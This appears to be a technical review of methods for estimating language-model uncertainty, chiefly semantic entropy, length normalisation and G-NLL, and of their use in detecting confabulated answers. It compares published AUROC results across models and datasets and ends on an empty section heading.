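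Competition between phrasings can badly distort an uncertainty score without changing which answer wins. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which the winner can't change: the total probability of all unlisted strings must be smaller than the gap between the top two options. If "USA" has a probability of 0.6, "Canada" has 0.1, and other strings share 0.3, "USA" would still win even if all the other strings were names for Canada. But if they were all names for the United States, the model's confidence in that answer would be 0.9, not 0.6.

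### Long answers and unimportant words

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers tend to look more uncertain than short ones. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the negative log-probability is 1.05 for ten tokens and 2.11 for twenty. The longer answer looks twice as uncertain, although each token was equally probable. Kuhn and colleagues point out that longer sentences therefore tend to contribute more to an entropy estimate.

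The product also weights every token equally, whether or not the fact depends on it. Suppose two models each write a sentence naming the target of the drug Sotorasib. The first assigns a probability of 0.5 to its opening word and 0.99 to the final letter of "G12C", while the second assigns 0.99 to the word and 0.5 to the letter. If every other token has a probability of 1, both sentences have a probability of 0.495, but the uncertainty is about wording in the first and about the drug's target in the second.

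Kuhn and colleagues expect semantic entropy to reduce this problem, since it adds together the probabilities of sentences that differ only in unimportant words. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that unimportant words will still influence the result too much. Other researchers have tried giving more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found this counterproductive in most of the settings tested.

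### What dividing by length assumes

The usual correction for length replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer s with n tokens,

p̄(s | x) = exp( (1/n) × Σᵢ ln P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ).

An answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9 now scores 0.9 at any length. Kuhn and colleagues interpret this as assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. The assumption is reasonable if the extra words are padding, but it fails if longer answers make more claims or if harder questions need longer answers.

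*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) tested how several uncertainty scores changed with the length of Llama 3.1 8B's output in translation, summarisation and school mathematics. Longer outputs looked more uncertain when scored by plain sequence probability but less uncertain when scored by perplexity, which is 1/p̄, so perplexity had overcorrected for length.

Translation quality hardly changed with length, so neither trend was justified there. In mathematics, accuracy fell as solutions got longer, so a good uncertainty score should rise somewhat with length. Vashurin and colleagues propose fitting a straight line to the scores against length and keeping only the deviations from it. To preserve a real link between length and quality, they also need examples of known quality, which a user may not have.

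One reason for the overshoot may be that averaging dilutes the effect of the word that matters. Suppose a ten-token sentence about Sotorasib has nine tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one decisive token with a probability of 0.5. The sentence has a probability of 0.46, but the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.92. Each predictable word raises this score without making the model any more certain of the fact.

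Normalisation also doesn't merge synonyms. If every answer in the illustration with models A and B had six tokens, dividing the log-probabilities by six would give 0.35 for A and 0.18 for B, which is still the wrong order. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) notes that the normalised values are no longer the probabilities with which the model produces its answers. An "entropy" computed from them is a heuristic, and the decomposition above doesn't strictly apply to it.

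Holtzman and colleagues suggest why dividing by length often helps anyway. Tokenisers tend to produce vocabularies whose tokens are about equally common, so the number of tokens in a phrase roughly indicates how rare the phrase is. Dividing by length would then be a cruder version of their own correction.

Results differ on how much length normalisation helps. Kuhn and colleagues saw a large effect on CoQA, a dataset with some longer answers, and none on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are mostly single words or very short phrases. *TokUR* (2025) reports that on mathematics problems, normalisation lowered the AUROC of plain log-likelihood but raised the AUROC of another score, Self-Certainty, from 0.24 to 0.71 on one benchmark. The drop for log-likelihood makes sense if longer solutions are more often wrong, because dividing by length removes a useful signal of error.

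Ielanskyi and colleagues say that normalisation was harmful in practically every setting except one that tests whether a score rises when the input is scrambled. Their question-answering results don't fit that summary well, since semantic entropy ranked among the top three methods 56% of the time with normalisation and 13% without it. It seems safer to test normalisation for each method and task.

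### Measures that count shared words

Another way to avoid penalising rewordings is to measure how much the sampled answers overlap. Kuhn and colleagues compare semantic entropy with a measure of this sort, which averages a score called ROUGE-L over pairs of answers. If two answers have m and n words, and the longest run of words that appears in both in the same order (with gaps allowed) has L words, then

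ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

The sentences "The target of Sotorasib is KRAS G12C" and "The target of Sotorasib is KRAS G12D" share six of their seven words in the same order, so they score 12/14, or 0.86. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" share three words if we treat "France" and "France's" as different, but those words appear in reverse order. The longest sequence they share in the same order is therefore one word, and the score is 2/10, or 0.20. The contradictory sentences score much higher than the two that mean the same thing.

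Word-level entropy can therefore be high when the answers are only paraphrases of each other. Word overlap can lead to the opposite error, scoring conflicting answers as similar. This second error is arguably worse in a warning signal, because it hides a confabulation instead of raising a false alarm. It is most likely when a small difference in spelling changes the answer, as in dates, doses and gene names.

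Researchers have also used word overlap to grade answers against a reference, which can bias a comparison between uncertainty scores. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3. Under that rule, "KRAS G12D" passes when the reference is "KRAS G12C", with a score of 0.5. "The capital of France is Paris" fails when the reference is "Paris", with a score of 0.29. (They report similar results with other grading rules, including exact matching.)

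The second kind of grading mistake favours plain probability. A full sentence has a low probability because it is long, and the grader may mark it wrong for the same reason, so the low probability appears to have detected an error. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders. Using answer length as the suspicion score was competitive under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last when a language model did the grading. The language-model graders also agreed best with human judgements of 450 answers.

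Random grading mistakes lower the score of any useful method but don't change the methods' order, whereas a grader that shares a bias with one of the methods can change it. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a grader flips each label with probability p, an AUROC of A becomes A(1 − 2p) + p. With 10% of labels flipped, 0.80 becomes 0.74.

### The case for simple probability scores

The argument against word-level measures applies only when an answer can be worded in many ways. If a question calls for a single letter, a number or a short name, each meaning has few likely wordings, so H(S | C, x) is close to zero and word-level entropy nearly equals entropy over meanings. Grouping answers by meaning then corrects little and can introduce mistakes.

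Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, go further and argue for using only the probability of the single most likely answer. Entropy comes from judging predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If we instead judge a prediction only by whether its top choice was right, the matching measure of uncertainty is

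1 − max P(s | x),

where the maximum runs over all possible strings. Nobody can search them all, so they take the answer from greedy decoding and use its negative log-probability, which they call G-NLL.

This needs one answer instead of ten and avoids the noise in estimating entropy from a small sample. In simulations with a tiny vocabulary, where the true values could be computed, greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum, while entropy estimates still varied a lot even with several samples.

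G-NLL has the same flaw as word-level entropy in the example of models A and B. The most likely string has a probability of 1/8 for A and 1/3 for B, so G-NLL is 2.08 for A and 1.10 for B, the same values as the entropy. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't explicitly account for meaning.

It did well in their experiments all the same. They tested six models on trivia, Google search questions and simple mathematics, and compared G-NLL with several kinds of entropy computed from ten samples. G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 settings. Averaging the published results over the six models gives the following figures, where semantic entropy is the version that uses only the share of samples with each meaning:

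| Answers | Grader | Word-level entropy | Semantic entropy | G-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | Word overlap | 0.779 | 0.807 | 0.826 |
| Short phrases | Language model | 0.691 | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| Full sentences | Language model | 0.563 | 0.606 | 0.617 |

The table supports both the argument about wording and the case for G-NLL. With the same grader, the gap between word-level and semantic entropy is 0.018 for short phrases and 0.043 for full sentences, which can be paraphrased in more ways. G-NLL's lead over semantic entropy is also slightly larger under the word-overlap grader, as expected if that grader inflates the scores of plain probability.

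The averages combine three base models and three instruction-trained models, and the results differ between the two groups. When the instruction-trained models answered in full sentences, semantic entropy averaged 0.613 and G-NLL 0.597, so G-NLL's overall lead on full sentences comes from the base models. For the largest instruction-trained model, Llama 3.1 70B, G-NLL did not come first in any of the three settings. These results give little reason to prefer G-NLL for checking a chatbot's ordinary prose, except that it needs much less computation.

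Ielanskyi and colleagues, who include all three G-NLL authors, later compared the methods on a wider range of tasks and found that simple scores were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering, and that no method was best everywhere. On question answering, when they averaged over several language-model graders to reduce the influence of any one, normalised semantic entropy ranked in the top three 56% of the time and G-NLL 38%. With the grader that most favoured each method, the figures rose to 67% and 69%. An evaluator could therefore put either method ahead by choosing a grader that favours it.

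G-NLL also differs from semantic entropy in two ways at once, because it uses strings instead of meanings and the distribution's highest probability instead of its entropy. Aichberger and colleagues' results isolate the first difference, since they include entropy over strings and entropy over meanings, both computed from sequence probabilities. Moving from strings to meanings raised the average AUROC from 0.677 to 0.690 without length normalisation and from 0.689 to 0.703 with it.

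They also describe using the probability of the most likely *meaning*, which would keep the simplicity of a maximum while ignoring wording. In the illustration, this would be 1 for model A and 1/3 for model B, which ranks them correctly. Estimating it requires several samples and a way to group them, so it would save no computation over semantic entropy. They leave a detailed test to future work.

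## Semantic entropy: measuring uncertainty over meanings

To measure uncertainty over meanings, a program has to decide which answers mean the same thing. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues proposed that two answers share a meaning if each entails the other, so that anyone who accepts one as an answer to the question must accept the other. Farquhar and colleagues kept this rule in 2024, but changed the entropy calculation and ran a much larger test.

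### From ten answers to one number

The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question (usually ten), changing only the random seed.
2. Sort the answers into meaning clusters. The first answer starts a cluster. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, add it to a cluster if the two entail each other, and start a new cluster with it if nothing matches.
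3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and compute the entropy over the clusters.

If x is the question and s an answer, a cluster c has the probability

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in c,

and the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over the clusters.

In the earlier example of an invented model that outputs "Paris", "It's Paris" or "London", the first two answers entail each other, so they form one cluster with a probability of 0.9. The entropy over clusters is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33, compared with 0.94 over strings. The other invented model outputs "Rome" instead of "It's Paris", so none of its answers merge and its entropy stays at 0.94.

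A second language model usually judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They attached the question to each answer, because "Paris" alone isn't a claim and so can't entail "The capital of France is Paris". Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 instead, with a prompt containing the question and both answers.

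### Estimating the entropy from a sample

The formula for SE(x) assumes that we know every cluster and its full probability, but ten samples reveal only some of the clusters and some of the wordings in each. Kuhn and colleagues therefore printed an estimate,

SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) Σ ln P(Cᵢ | x),

where |C| is the number of clusters found and the sum runs over them. They describe it as unbiased. That would be true of an average over sampled *answers*, if we knew the cluster probabilities, because Paris would then count nine times in ten. The printed average runs over *clusters*, so London counts as much as Paris. Suppose the samples have turned up every answer in both invented cases. The formula then gives 1.20 for the model that almost always says Paris and 1.30 for the one that wavers between Paris and Rome. The true values are 0.33 and 0.94, so most of the difference has disappeared.

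Farquhar and colleagues weight each cluster by its own probability. They first rescale the probabilities of the clusters found so that they add up to 1,

P̂(Cᵢ) = P(Cᵢ | x) / Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | x),

and then compute

SE(x) ≈ −Σ P̂(Cᵢ) ln P̂(Cᵢ).

They need the rescaling because they divide each answer's log-probability by its length, which can make the cluster "probabilities" add up to more than 1. This version gives the right values on the two invented cases. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues report that the change worked much better in practice. They also say it should leave the expected value the same, a claim that fits an average over answers better than it fits the formula printed in 2023.

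A third version, discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the answers. It replaces each cluster's probability with the cluster's share of the sample, nᵢ/N, where nᵢ is the number of answers in the cluster and N is the number sampled. Five answers of "Paris", four of "It's Paris" and one of "London" again give an entropy of 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues devised this version for GPT-4, which did not expose its token probabilities at the time, and found that it worked about as well as the version that uses those probabilities. It also avoids the question of whether to normalise for length.

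### The first tests

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on Meta's OPT models, with up to 30 billion parameters. On the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, compared with 0.80 for length-normalised word-level entropy. On CoQA, where the model reads a passage before answering, the scores were 0.77 and 0.75 respectively.

Those gains are small, but the number of clusters was also informative. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Counting meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. Farquhar and colleagues later found subtle tokenisation bugs in the 2023 code, which they say had made the results much worse than they should have been.

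The 2024 study is the founding test of the method as people now use it, although newer models have since replaced all those in it. Farquhar and colleagues took 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school mathematics problems). Six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, answered in one sentence each without any context passage. GPT-4 graded the answers against the reference answers. Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the mean AUROCs were as follows:

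| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Word-level entropy, length-normalised | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

P(True) uses the model to evaluate its own answer. The prompt contains a question, a list of "brainstormed" answers that the model sampled earlier, and one proposed answer, which the model must label true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to the option "True". In the example that Kuhn and colleagues reproduce, the question is who the third US president was, the list includes Thomas Jefferson twice, and the proposed answer is James Monroe. The method works poorly without worked examples, so Farquhar and colleagues put up to 20 questions with correct true-or-false verdicts in the prompt. P(True) and semantic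 entropy both use the same ten samples, but in P(True) the model itself has to interpret how they disagree. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might become more competitive in very capable models.

The trained classifier, which is the probe on the model's final activations mentioned earlier, can in principle learn to detect any kind of error, including the consistent errors that semantic entropy can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues infer from its lower score that confabulations make up a large share of the errors. This is weak evidence, since a simple classifier trained on 400 questions per dataset may have missed errors that a better one would find.

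They also call their results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the scoring counts every wrong answer as a target. That is plausible, but nobody labelled the errors as arbitrary or consistent, so the experiment gives no separate figure for confabulations. A confabulation is by definition an answer that varies, so a measure of variation should catch most of them almost automatically, which makes the 0.790 for errors in general more informative.

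A second score in the study, rejection accuracy, is the accuracy on the questions that remain after the system declines those with the highest entropy. This is closer to what a user would notice. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right. If it declines the 20 most uncertain, 15 of which it would have got wrong, it gets 55 of the remaining 80 right, or 69%. The area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC) summarises this accuracy over all possible cut-offs. Semantic entropy did best on that measure too. Unlike the AUROC, the AURAC depends heavily on how accurate the model was to begin with, so it is poorly suited to comparing models.

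### What counts as the same meaning

Two examples from Llama 2 Chat 70B show the clustering step working and failing. For the earlier question about the protein STARD10, Farquhar and colleagues print three answers, each with a different account of its function. No two of them entail each other, so each forms its own cluster. Counting those three alone gives an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. The method correctly predicts a confabulation. (Word-level entropy does too, since the answers differ in wording as well as in meaning.)

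The failure is on a question about when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service. One of the three printed answers is 1998, and the other two are 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program made two clusters and wrongly predicted a confabulation. The semantic entropy of the three printed answers is 0.64 when it should be zero. Word-level entropy correctly predicted that there was no confabulation.

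Mutual entailment is the wrong test when answers differ in how much detail they include. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a more extreme case. A model asked for the capital of Australia answered "Canberra" in nearly every sample but added made-up history and statistics. The short answers didn't entail the long ones, so the entropy was close to its maximum. Extracting the bare answer before clustering fixed the problem. The high score was right in a sense, since the invented details were probably confabulations, but it would have misled anyone who only wanted to know the capital.

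Another remedy is to relax the rule. For their work on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues merged two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This would put both BSkyB answers in one cluster. But matching under the relaxed rule isn't transitive, so A can match B and B can match C even when A doesn't match C. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates match it and the entropy is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins it, "3 May 1998" contradicts it, and the entropy is 0.64. The score depends on the order of the answers, which carries no information. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their stricter rule can have the same problem because the classifier sometimes merges answers that aren't quite equivalent, though they rarely saw it matter.

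Merging can also go wrong because two answers may be equivalent for one question but not for another. For "Encephalitis is an inflammation of what?", the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, which Farquhar and colleagues count as a mistake. The two phrases might be interchangeable in a conversation about which specialist to see. The classifier therefore needs the question, but including it can cause other problems. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* reports that when each answer was wrapped in a template with the question, the NLI model stopped recognising entailment even between nearly identical answers. The model had not seen text in that format during training.

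Sometimes no single grouping is right. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, tells its clustering model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class and to separate those that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs of the same class, so both rules apply to them. The study says that several valid groupings may exist and that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. That may be enough for ranking questions by entropy, provided the model groups the answers to every question at about the same level of detail. If it splits drugs for some questions and merges them for others, the entropies are no longer comparable.

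Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 clustering judgements by hand on each dataset and found 93% correct on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, where many of the answers were nonsense, accuracy fell to 61%. Even a small error rate matters, because the program makes many comparisons per question. If ten answers all agree, it makes nine comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false split, 37% of such questions would have at least one spurious cluster.

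Real mistakes, however, aren't independent and seem to occur mostly in particular kinds of answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an audit in which a person reviewed a Claude model's verdicts. The audit found the clustering 94% accurate. Most of the errors came from refusals, where the NLI model put different ways of saying "I am not sure" in separate clusters. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this audit as evidence that clustering is reliable for factual questions, which seems fair for answers that make a claim.

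Refusals need attention because chatbots now decline to answer far more often than the models of 2023 did. Ten differently worded refusals can receive the same score as ten different cities if the clustering step fails to group them. If the grader also counts refusals as wrong answers, this mistake *raises* the AUROC. A careful evaluation would remove refusals first and report them separately.

### Uncertainty about facts in a biography

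A paragraph makes many claims, so two paragraphs about the same person almost never entail each other. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't help either. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentence might describe someone's family on one run and their profession on the next. The model is uncertain about which fact to mention next, and this uncertainty, like uncertainty about phrasing, is weak evidence of whether it knows either fact.

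Their solution is to turn each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
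5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

Suppose a biography says that a chemist was born in Leeds. One of the questions might be "Where was she born?" If the three new answers are all Leeds, the entropy is zero. If they are York, Hull and Leeds, then counting the original claim gives three clusters, with shares of 1/2 for Leeds and 1/4 each for York and Hull, and the entropy is 1.04. Because the question fixes the topic, the model can no longer switch to another, such as her career.

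Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, and manual checking found 45 of them false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate once the system had rejected the most suspect fifth of the claims.

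The sample is small, and claims from the same biography aren't independent, so the exact margins mean little. The procedure also needs 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography in the study. Farquhar and colleagues report that the weakest step was writing the questions, which sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim. If no question covers the chemist's birthplace, the procedure doesn't check it, however many answers the model gives.

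GPT-4 also often refused to answer the questions. When more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", the program set the uncertainty to its maximum. This is sensible for checking a claim the model has already made. If its text gives a birthplace but its later answers are mostly "unknown", there is good reason to doubt the birthplace.

### Graded similarity in place of hard groups

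Hard clustering can't represent partial agreement, so it must treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as either the same answer or two unrelated ones. Several later methods instead score the similarity of each pair of answers between 0 and 1. They put these scores in a square matrix, scale it so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and compute the entropy of the eigenvalues, which reflect roughly how many different meanings the answers have.

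For two answers with similarity k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. Identical answers give eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and an entropy of zero. Unrelated answers give 1/2 and 1/2 and an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Hard clusters would give the same values in both cases. If the similarity between the two BSkyB answers were 0.8, the eigenvalues would be 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy 0.33, so the difference in precision would add some entropy, but less than a full contradiction would.

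The method in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* builds on this idea. It lets each answer belong partly to several groups, makes a matrix from the groups, and replaces the usual entropy with a Rényi entropy,

U = (1/(1 − α)) ln Σ λᵢ^α,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. The parameter α controls how much small eigenvalues count. They may reflect a rare but real alternative answer or just noise in the similarities. The best setting in the tests was α = 2, which turns the 0.33 of the BSkyB example into 0.20.

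On four question-answering datasets, letting answers belong partly to several groups gave higher AUROCs than assigning each answer to a single group, with the rest of the method unchanged. This comparison isolates the benefit of soft groups quite well, though only within this method.

Results also depend on how similarity is measured. Sentence embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, tend to place answers on the same topic close together even if they contradict each other. A similarity graph based almost entirely on embeddings did worst, and an equal mix of embeddings and entailment scores did best. The answers "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" would have very similar embeddings, so a graded method that relied on embeddings could miss the error that semantic entropy was designed to detect.

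*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a review of uncertainty methods, describes another approach, Self-Assessment. This approach keeps the hard clusters but presents them to the model as options in a multiple-choice question and measures the probability the model assigns to each. It combines the grouping step of semantic entropy with something like P(True).

### Getting by with fewer samples

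Small samples miss rare answers. If a model answers Paris 90% of the time and London 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five samples will all be Paris, and a 35% chance that ten will. The discrete estimate is then zero, although the true value is 0.33. If a model instead picks a birthday evenly from 365 dates, the true entropy is ln 365, or 5.90, but the discrete estimate from ten answers can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared estimates from small samples with a reference value from 100 samples per question, and found that the discrete estimate was too low at the usual sample sizes.

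One family of corrections starts from the probability that the next answer would have a meaning not yet seen, which *SENECA* (2026) calls the missing mass. The standard estimate for it, M, is the number of clusters that contain exactly one answer, divided by N. This is the same Good–Turing reasoning that Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays that appear only once in the training data. A correction by Chao and Shen from 2003 shrinks each cluster's share to pᵢ = (1 − M)nᵢ/N, to leave room for the missing meanings, and then computes

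H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N).

The denominator is the chance that a cluster of that size appears in N samples, so rare clusters get more weight to make up for those that didn't appear. If ten answers form clusters of 7, 2 and 1, the plain estimate is 0.80 and the corrected one is 1.00. The corrected estimate can be too high when a very rare answer turns up early, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* notes about its own coverage-adjusted estimate.

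Correcting the entropy estimate doesn't necessarily improve detection, since the AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked. The birthday question gets far too low a score from ten samples, but it still ranks above almost everything else. Tied scores are a bigger problem when samples are very small. With two samples, the discrete estimate can only be 0 or ln 2, so every question on which the two answers agree gets the same score.

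*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) addresses both problems with Bayesian statistics. The method assigns probabilities to the possible distributions over meanings, updates those probabilities using the sampled answers, and then uses them to average the entropy. Suppose there are only two possible meanings and every split between them is equally likely at the start. The expected entropy is then 0.46 after two answers that agree and 0.25 after ten. Computing entropy directly from the answer counts gives zero in both cases, even though ten matching answers are stronger evidence than two.

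They also use the token probabilities. A meaning must be at least as probable as all its sampled wordings put together, which rules out many distributions. If the first answer alone has a probability of 0.95, the entropy has to be low, and a second sample would add little. This is why the method can produce a useful score from a single answer. In the adaptive version, the program keeps sampling until the remaining uncertainty about the entropy is small enough, so harder questions get more samples. (The paper prints the inequality in this stopping rule the wrong way round.)

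Ciosek and colleagues report that they needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' estimators for the same AUROC. Averaging their published results over four of the five datasets from 2024 (all but BioASQ) gives these AUROCs:

| Model | P(True) | Discrete, 2 samples | Bayesian, 2 samples | Discrete, 5 samples | Bayesian, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
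| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

With two samples the Bayesian estimate is clearly better, but with five it adds only 0.01 to 0.02. The P(True) column supports the earlier guess that this method would improve in more capable models. P(True) was worse than chance for Llama 2, but for Mistral Small, a 2025 model, it did about as well as the Bayesian estimate from two samples (0.73 and 0.71 respectively on NQ-Open).

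Taking more than ten samples seems to help little. Kuhn and colleagues saw no significant gain from going up to 20, and the soft-group method levelled off at around ten in a test of 3 to 50. *Anchor and Check* (2026) found that ten samples were no better than five on three models. The result held when an NLI model did the clustering, so it wasn't caused by exact matching failing to merge paraphrases.

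Farquhar and colleagues estimate that measuring semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the computation of generating a single answer, and they say that about five samples are plenty. Grouping ten answers by meaning takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison means checking entailment in both directions. The extra computation may be acceptable for a question about a drug dose, but a service that answers millions of casual questions would have to decide which ones to check.

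### Results on newer models

The replications from 2025 and 2026 mostly use small open models. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy had the following AUROCs:

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.701 |

On trivia, these results are close to or better than the 2024 average of 0.790. The medical questions were much harder, and Llama answered only 22% of them correctly. For Llama, semantic entropy scored higher than the probability of the answer by 0.22 on TriviaQA and 0.08 on BioASQ, but the two scored about the same on MedicalQA (0.688 and 0.690). One dataset isn't enough to explain why, but it would be risky to assume that a result on trivia holds for medicine, where people most want to be warned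 about wrong answers.

The advantage over word-level entropy can also be very small. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports that, for one of its models, AUROCs averaged over eight datasets were 0.621 for semantic entropy, 0.632 for the discrete version and 0.613 for length-normalised word-level entropy. On NQ-Open, all three were at about 0.50, which is chance level. The discrete version again performed no worse despite ignoring the token probabilities, which is good news for users of commercial models.

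*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested models compressed to run on a phone or laptop. With Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.691 on closed-book TriviaQA, compared with 0.836 for a simple measure based on shared words. With Qwen2.5 3B, semantic entropy came first, with 0.892 against 0.873. But Llama answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, so each AUROC depends on very few correct answers, and the confidence intervals overlap. Llama's 6% accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the 64% that a model of the same name achieved on TriviaQA in the study above. Differences in prompting, grading or compression must account for much of that gap, and any of these could also change the ranking of the detectors.

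In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Token entropy was almost zero for both right and wrong answers, but the answers varied between samples. Sending the questions with high semantic entropy to a larger model raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, but used about 640 tokens per question instead of 2 to 120. This approach did not help with Gemma 3 1B, which gave the same wrong answers each time.

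The contrast between the two kinds of entropy is suspicious, though. A single-letter answer has no wording to vary, so the two should be nearly equal. In one of Mudgal's examples, Qwen 0.5B answers "D" with a token entropy of zero, yet five samples give D, A, B, D and C. If "D" had a probability above 0.999, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would almost never produce anything else. The token entropy and the samples can't reflect the same probabilities, so they were probably measured under different conditions. Each test also had only 20 to 50 questions. The experiment is evidence that disagreement between samples can help decide when to consult a larger model, but it is weaker evidence that semantic entropy finds something token probabilities miss.

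## Where variation in meaning and lack of knowledge come apart

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Using it to measure ignorance can go wrong in two ways. A model may lack a fact and still give the same answer every time, as Gemma 3 1B did in Mudgal's tests. Answers may also differ in meaning because the question has more than one good answer, even when the model has the fact.

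### Errors that repeat

Entropy depends on how probable the answers are, not on which of them is true. Suppose one model names Canberra as the capital of Australia 95% of the time and Sydney 5% of the time, and another does the reverse. Both have a semantic entropy of 0.20. A score computed only from these probabilities cannot distinguish the two models, however many samples it uses.

A model that has learned a misconception, such as the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked. Farquhar and colleagues detect confabulation by measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning, so their method would miss this error. They acknowledge that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

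Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They sampled five answers to each question. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 when the model was right and 0.115 when it was wrong, whereas five answers with five different meanings would give 1.61. With so little variation in meaning, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58. Probes trained on the models' activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92 (the paper's main comparison gives 0.80 to 0.94).

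The probes, however, scored answers supplied with the dataset, including right and wrong answers to the same question, while semantic entropy scored answers the model wrote itself. Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so it could do no better than chance on the probes' task. Cho and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, which reduces variation. The 2024 study drew ten samples at temperature 1, and those settings might have given semantic entropy a somewhat better result here.

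The same paper has a cleaner comparison that uses one method on different questions. P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether an answer is correct, had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B on three ordinary datasets but 0.48 on TruthfulQA. Another table gives 0.64 for the same model on TruthfulQA, so the exact figure depends on the set-up. P(True) doesn't measure variation, but it also relies on the model's own output probabilities and fails when the model has learned the wrong answer.

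### Certain and wrong about facts the model can recall

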